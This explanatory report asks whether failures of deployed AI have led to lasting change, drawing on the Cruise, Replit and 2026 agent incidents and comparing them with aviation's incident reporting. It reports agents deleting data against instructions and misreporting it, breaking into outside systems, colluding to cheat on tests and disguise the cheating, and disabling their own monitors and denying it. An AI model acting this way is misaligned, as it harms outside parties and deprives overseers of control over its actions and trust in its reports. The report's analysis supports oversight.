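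Audits can reveal hidden quality, but their value depends on whom the auditor has to please. Under the Orange Book, an American government security standard, the government evaluated products it intended to use. A later European scheme let sellers hire and pay the evaluators, and the international Common Criteria kept that arrangement. Sellers could then look for the evaluator who asked the fewest questions. Evaluators could in theory lose their licences, but Anderson found the results unsatisfactory in all of the about six disputed cases he had been involved in, though disputes are not a fair sample of all evaluations. The FAA's reliance on Boeing employees created a similar conflict of interest.

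Recent AI rules give auditors little power. California's law on advanced AI, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, but it does not require independent audits. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. Gan notes that the accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed. In Gan's model, its audits could encourage more safety work but would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from moving faster.

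An audit affects a release only if someone has to act on the result. Kroll and colleagues argue that staff who are free to raise a concern may still fail to prevent an accident unless the organisation has agreed in advance to treat that concern as decisive. The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme has such a rule. A comparable rule for AI would let an auditor delay a release until the developer had corrected any fault the audit found, and would prevent the developer from replacing the auditor.

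## Have failures of deployed AI led to lasting changes?

AI companies have made real changes after failures, sometimes within days, but most of those changes are too recent to count as lasting. The clearest changes followed incidents in 2026 in which AI agents being tested broke into other organisations' computers. Companies could respond quickly once another company's incident became public, but they were much slower to notice their own incidents, one of which went undiscovered for about seven months.

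### A pedestrian under a robotaxi

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her too. Cruise later said the car's software had mistaken the frontal collision for a side impact. The car therefore pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet and adding to her serious injuries.

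Cruise did not mention the dragging in its first explanations to regulators and the public, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024). California withdrew the company's permit to run driverless cars before the end of the month (Fortune, 2024). Cruise then stopped its driverless service everywhere, and its chief executive resigned.

Cruise hired a law firm to investigate. The firm blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, but found that staff had not intentionally misled anyone (Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024)). But in November 2024, Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash, and agreed to pay $500,000.

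To address the crash itself, the company recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that a car would stay still after a similar collision. But General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service in December 2024, citing the time and money needed to expand it in a competitive market. The software change went out of use along with the service.

There is little evidence that other operators learned from the Cruise crash. In May 2025 a scooter rider in San Francisco hit a robotaxi belonging to Zoox, an Amazon company, and fell beside it. The car began to move again while the rider was still close by, though it did not touch the rider again. Zoox recalled 270 vehicles and changed the software to prevent this. The two crashes differed in many ways, but in both, a car moved after a collision without accounting for the person next to it or under it, so the Cruise crash had given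 Zoox good reason to test for this hazard.

### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was trying out a coding agent made by Replit. He had told it to make no more changes, but it deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then wrongly reported that he could not restore the data.

Replit's chief executive apologised within days. The company began automatically separating the database that an agent works on from the one that customers use, and announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. Software engineers had kept test and live systems apart for decades, and Replit was extending that practice to AI agents.

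Other makers of similar products also had safeguards, but the same hazard recurred. In late 2025, Google's coding tool Antigravity erased the contents of a user's drive when he had asked it to clear a much smaller folder. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that Amazon's coding agent Kiro had deleted and rebuilt part of a cloud service in December 2025, interrupting it for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an employee's overly broad access rights rather than the AI, and afterwards required a second person to review access to live systems. Access rights were also part of the problem at Replit, so Amazon's explanation is a reason to study that earlier case.

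### Agents that reached real systems

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were still being tested, but outsiders bore some of the consequences.

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack practice software. It had tried to isolate the agents from the internet and had switched off some safeguards to see what the models could do at their best. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents looked for the answers elsewhere, shared what they found on an unauthorised message board and eventually attacked Hugging Face. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the board were among those 198. OpenAI had trained the agents to keep trying, and they had no good way to give up.

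OpenAI had several warnings. In late May, a team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to one of the tests, but those on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. After an outage on 4 July, engineers repaired the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the internet by a different route. OpenAI acknowledges that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or understand its significance. The repair was single-loop learning, because engineers fixed the immediate fault before anyone had worked out why the agents kept looking for ways out.

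Anthropic began reviewing its own test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, according to a letter from Rep. Casar's office. It searched about 141,000 records and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found a fourth incident in records the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

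In all four incidents, an outside partner had built the test and mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic initially described the first three as closer to operational failures, because the models repeatedly called the real internet a simulation in their written reasoning. It withdrew that explanation after further experiments. The models had tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real, and some had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. When researchers replayed the worst incident with clearer signs that the target was real, Claude Mythos 5 mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The revised explanation gives other companies a reason to examine their models as well as their network settings.

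| Who ran the system | What happened | When | When it became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January 2026 | September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Three other Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| OpenAI | Agents in training used a message board and reached the internet | May 2026 | August |
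| OpenAI | Agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July (the attack); 21 July (OpenAI's part) |
| UK AI Security Institute | Claude Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a real software project | July 2026 | 4 August; detailed reviews on 23 October |
| OpenAI | An agent in training evaded a restriction on internet access | 20 September | By 25 September |
| OpenAI | Two agents disabled or weakened safety monitoring | 3 and 6 October | 20 October |

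Most of the table covers OpenAI and Anthropic because they have published detailed accounts, but other companies have had incidents too. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, also mentions weaknesses that came to light with Meta's Muse Spark. The Decoder reports that by late July METR had documented dozens more cases of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

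The delays have become shorter. Anthropic's January incident took about eight months to become public, while OpenAI's October incidents took about two weeks. This is partly because companies are now looking for incidents. The delays may also seem shorter because the table can't include recent incidents that companies haven't found yet.

### Did the remedies work?

OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on its latest models intended for release and moved staff to security, safety and alignment. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and stopped its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks.

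Anthropic also reassigned about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, but not in response to the summer's incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the start of this effort to early April, when the company judged that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. In April it also froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in more than 10% of them. The company admits that this work overlooked tests, especially those run by outside partners, which is where the incidents occurred.

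OpenAI's most promising change is that staff are now expected to pause an activity when monitoring raises one of the most severe alerts, unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, the staff on call had let the test continue. The new rule makes stopping the default, much as the Ariane 5 inquiry wanted engineers to assume that software was faulty until they had shown otherwise. The rule still depends on staff checking alerts carefully before they dismiss them. At Anthropic, reviewers wrongly dismissed some warnings about flawed training tasks as false positives.

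OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably too favourable, because the company had already used lessons from the attack to improve its monitors. Anthropic's results are less reassuring, because one of its new types of monitor, which reviews a model's reasoning after the event, would have missed the worst incident. The model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block an action, caught such behaviour reliably.

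In the September incident, as in May, an agent in training got onto the internet without permission, even though OpenAI had spent the summer strengthening its network controls. The weakness was different this time, and detection and response had improved since May. OpenAI stopped the affected training run. It then said that it would pause all other training, testing and use of tools by its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

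Some advanced agents were working soon after the pause began. On 3 October, an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol switched off alerts meant for OpenAI's security team while repairing a testing system. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told a programmer it had not (The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026)). Either the pause did not cover these jobs or it had already ended for them.

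OpenAI found several other cases in which agents had started software with monitoring turned off. In August, the company had made more monitoring one of its main remedies, so the October incidents exposed a gap in that remedy. It doesn't yet know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to avoid monitoring. It has promised further reviews and stricter requirements, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026).

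Anthropic has some evidence that its newer models stay within set limits more often. It put its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened test environment, most of which a model could solve only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 used files or login details from outside that area in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in 3.1%, or about 56 scenarios. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the new model voiced suspicion that it was being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which makes its behaviour elsewhere harder to predict.

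### Did the lessons travel?

The leading AI companies and their testers recognised that the Hugging Face attack was relevant to them. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* credits OpenAI's disclosure with prompting Anthropic's review, and urges other developers to conduct their own. In August METR (2026) reported that an initial scan of its tests had found no evidence of agents hacking outsiders. This vicarious learning took weeks, whereas steamboat owners had taken decades.

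Anthropic could have dismissed the attack because OpenAI's agents had broken out of a closed environment, while Anthropic's tests had mostly relied on correct settings to keep models offline. It investigated anyway and found a hazard with a different cause but the same result.

The two companies also drew similar conclusions about impossible tasks. OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for help when a task is broken. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every task has a solution. It also asks them to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as descriptions that may be false ("You do not have internet access"). The partners must also check that the environment is sealed before each test and watch the model while it runs.

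At least one incident has led to a permanent test. After Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library, where 15 systems installed it, Anthropic added a section on such uploads to its safety report for Mythos 5.2, as the blogger thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Software engineers do something similar when they write a test for each bug they fix, so that the bug cannot return unnoticed in a later version.

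These companies were unusually well placed to learn because they run similar systems, employ people who know one another and published their accounts within weeks. The lesson may take longer to reach a bank or hospital that gives an agent access to its computers, and the repeated accidents with coding tools suggest that it will.

### Who investigates?

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the July attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days between them at OpenAI's offices and published their own report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board. Within four hours the agents had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test, and they then spent days trying to disguise the cheating as genuine solutions.

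OpenAI had asked the investigators to look only at events from 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026). That period excludes the warnings in May and June, so the investigators could explain how the agents behaved but not why the company had failed to act sooner. Other organisations would probably find it more useful to know why OpenAI failed to act, since few run the same test, but all have to decide when to take an alert seriously. OpenAI published its own account of the missed warnings and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents.

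Anthropic has since gone further by agreeing to let METR investigate its incidents for an initial eight weeks, see records from outside the periods under investigation and talk to employees about confidential matters. In October it gave METR's researchers a level of access to internal systems comparable to an employee's, as Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

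Anthropic still has considerable control over what METR can publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review or removed any part of it, though it removed nothing. They had agreed to those terms before the new access began. In November METR published a separate study of how fast Anthropic is developing its models, and Anthropic's redactions limited how precisely METR could state some estimates. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). At that speed, there is less time to find out whether a safeguard built for one model works before the next model arrives.

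### How failures get recorded

Two public collections cover AI failures of all kinds. Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020, and editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. Its founders modelled it on aviation's accident databases. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically searches news stories for AI incidents and hazards.

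Both depend heavily on what journalists and companies make public, so neither could have recorded Anthropic's January incident before September. Their totals also rise when reporters take more interest in AI, which makes the totals a poor measure of how often systems fail. Both are more useful for finding earlier cases, if someone building a new product thinks to search them.

Laws now require AI developers to report some incidents. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI has signed, a developer has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to officials, not the public. It also notes that none of the categories covered an incident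 in which OpenAI's agents filled a disused wiki with posts, which was a sign of trouble but caused no obvious harm.

California's law also leaves out many near misses. Since January 2026, large developers have had 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. But a loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The state will begin publishing anonymous summaries of the reports in 2027.

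OpenAI has begun to fill the gap voluntarily. In September, it published six reports on misbehaving models and introduced a process for staff to report safety problems internally (Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*).

### The comparison with aviation

American aviation's system for reporting near misses grew out of a near miss that was not shared between airlines. In December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's pilots.

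In 1976 the government set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, controllers and mechanics send their reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before adding the reports to a public database. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report within ten days. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates serious accidents. It has legal powers to obtain evidence and can publish without the company's permission. It cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but the government must respond within 90 days to those it receives.

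| Step | American aviation | AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reports the failure | Confidential reports to NASA, plus compulsory accident reports | Companies search their own records; the law mostly covers serious harm |
| Investigators find the causes | An independent board with legal powers | The company, sometimes with outsiders it has invited |
| They record the result | Public reports and searchable databases | Company posts and databases based largely on news |
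| Others recognise it as relevant | Alerts and recommendations to particular organisations | Fast among leading developers in 2026, unclear elsewhere |
| They make a lasting change | Regulators can require it | Mostly voluntary and only months old |

On present evidence, reporting is the weakest step in AI, and later steps cannot make up for a failure that nobody reports. Three of Anthropic's incidents went unnoticed until a competitor's disclosure prompted a search, and that search missed the fourth. At OpenAI, people noticed the problem in May, but the leaders who could have acted on it did not hear about it. It is harder to judge whether changes last, because the main ones date only from August.

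Aviation's methods would need some changes for AI. A pilot knows when a flight has nearly ended badly, but an agent's dangerous action may be buried in one of millions of records that nobody reads. Much of the reporting will have to rely on automated searches, which can miss things, as Anthropic's first search did. Confidential reporting would still help with what people already know, such as an engineer's worry that colleagues are dismissing alerts too easily.

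### Does reform have to wait for a disaster?

Some people expect no lasting reform of AI until a much larger disaster occurs, and this view has some historical support. Congress passed an effective steamboat law only after decades of deaths, and even aviation's scheme for learning from near misses followed a crash that killed 92 people.

Recent events count against the strongest version of the claim. Anthropic started its security drive in April 2026, before any of the incidents became public. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, yet it led two companies to pause profitable work and open some of their records to outsiders. In the Cruise case, one serious injury was enough to take a whole fleet off the road, because California could withdraw a permit. The case suggests that a regulator that can enforce its rules doesn't have to wait for a large failure before acting.

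The claim that failures of deployed AI have led to lasting changes is more convincing for binding rules than for company practice. Most of the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic are voluntary, and a company can reverse them when a competitor pulls ahead or investors lose patience. Drug companies' attention to safety faded after serious errors, and the same may happen at OpenAI and Anthropic. In the United States, President Trump has urged the industry to regulate itself.

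A disaster would not guarantee a good reform either. Congress passed its first steamboat law after a terrible explosion, but the law left inspection weak, and NASA lost *Columbia* 17 years after *Challenger*. Some AI failures might also be too large to learn from afterwards. Testing whether the present changes last does not require a disaster. In a year's time, an outside body with access to OpenAI's records could count how often staff received a severe alert they could not explain within 30 minutes, and how often they then stopped the work.
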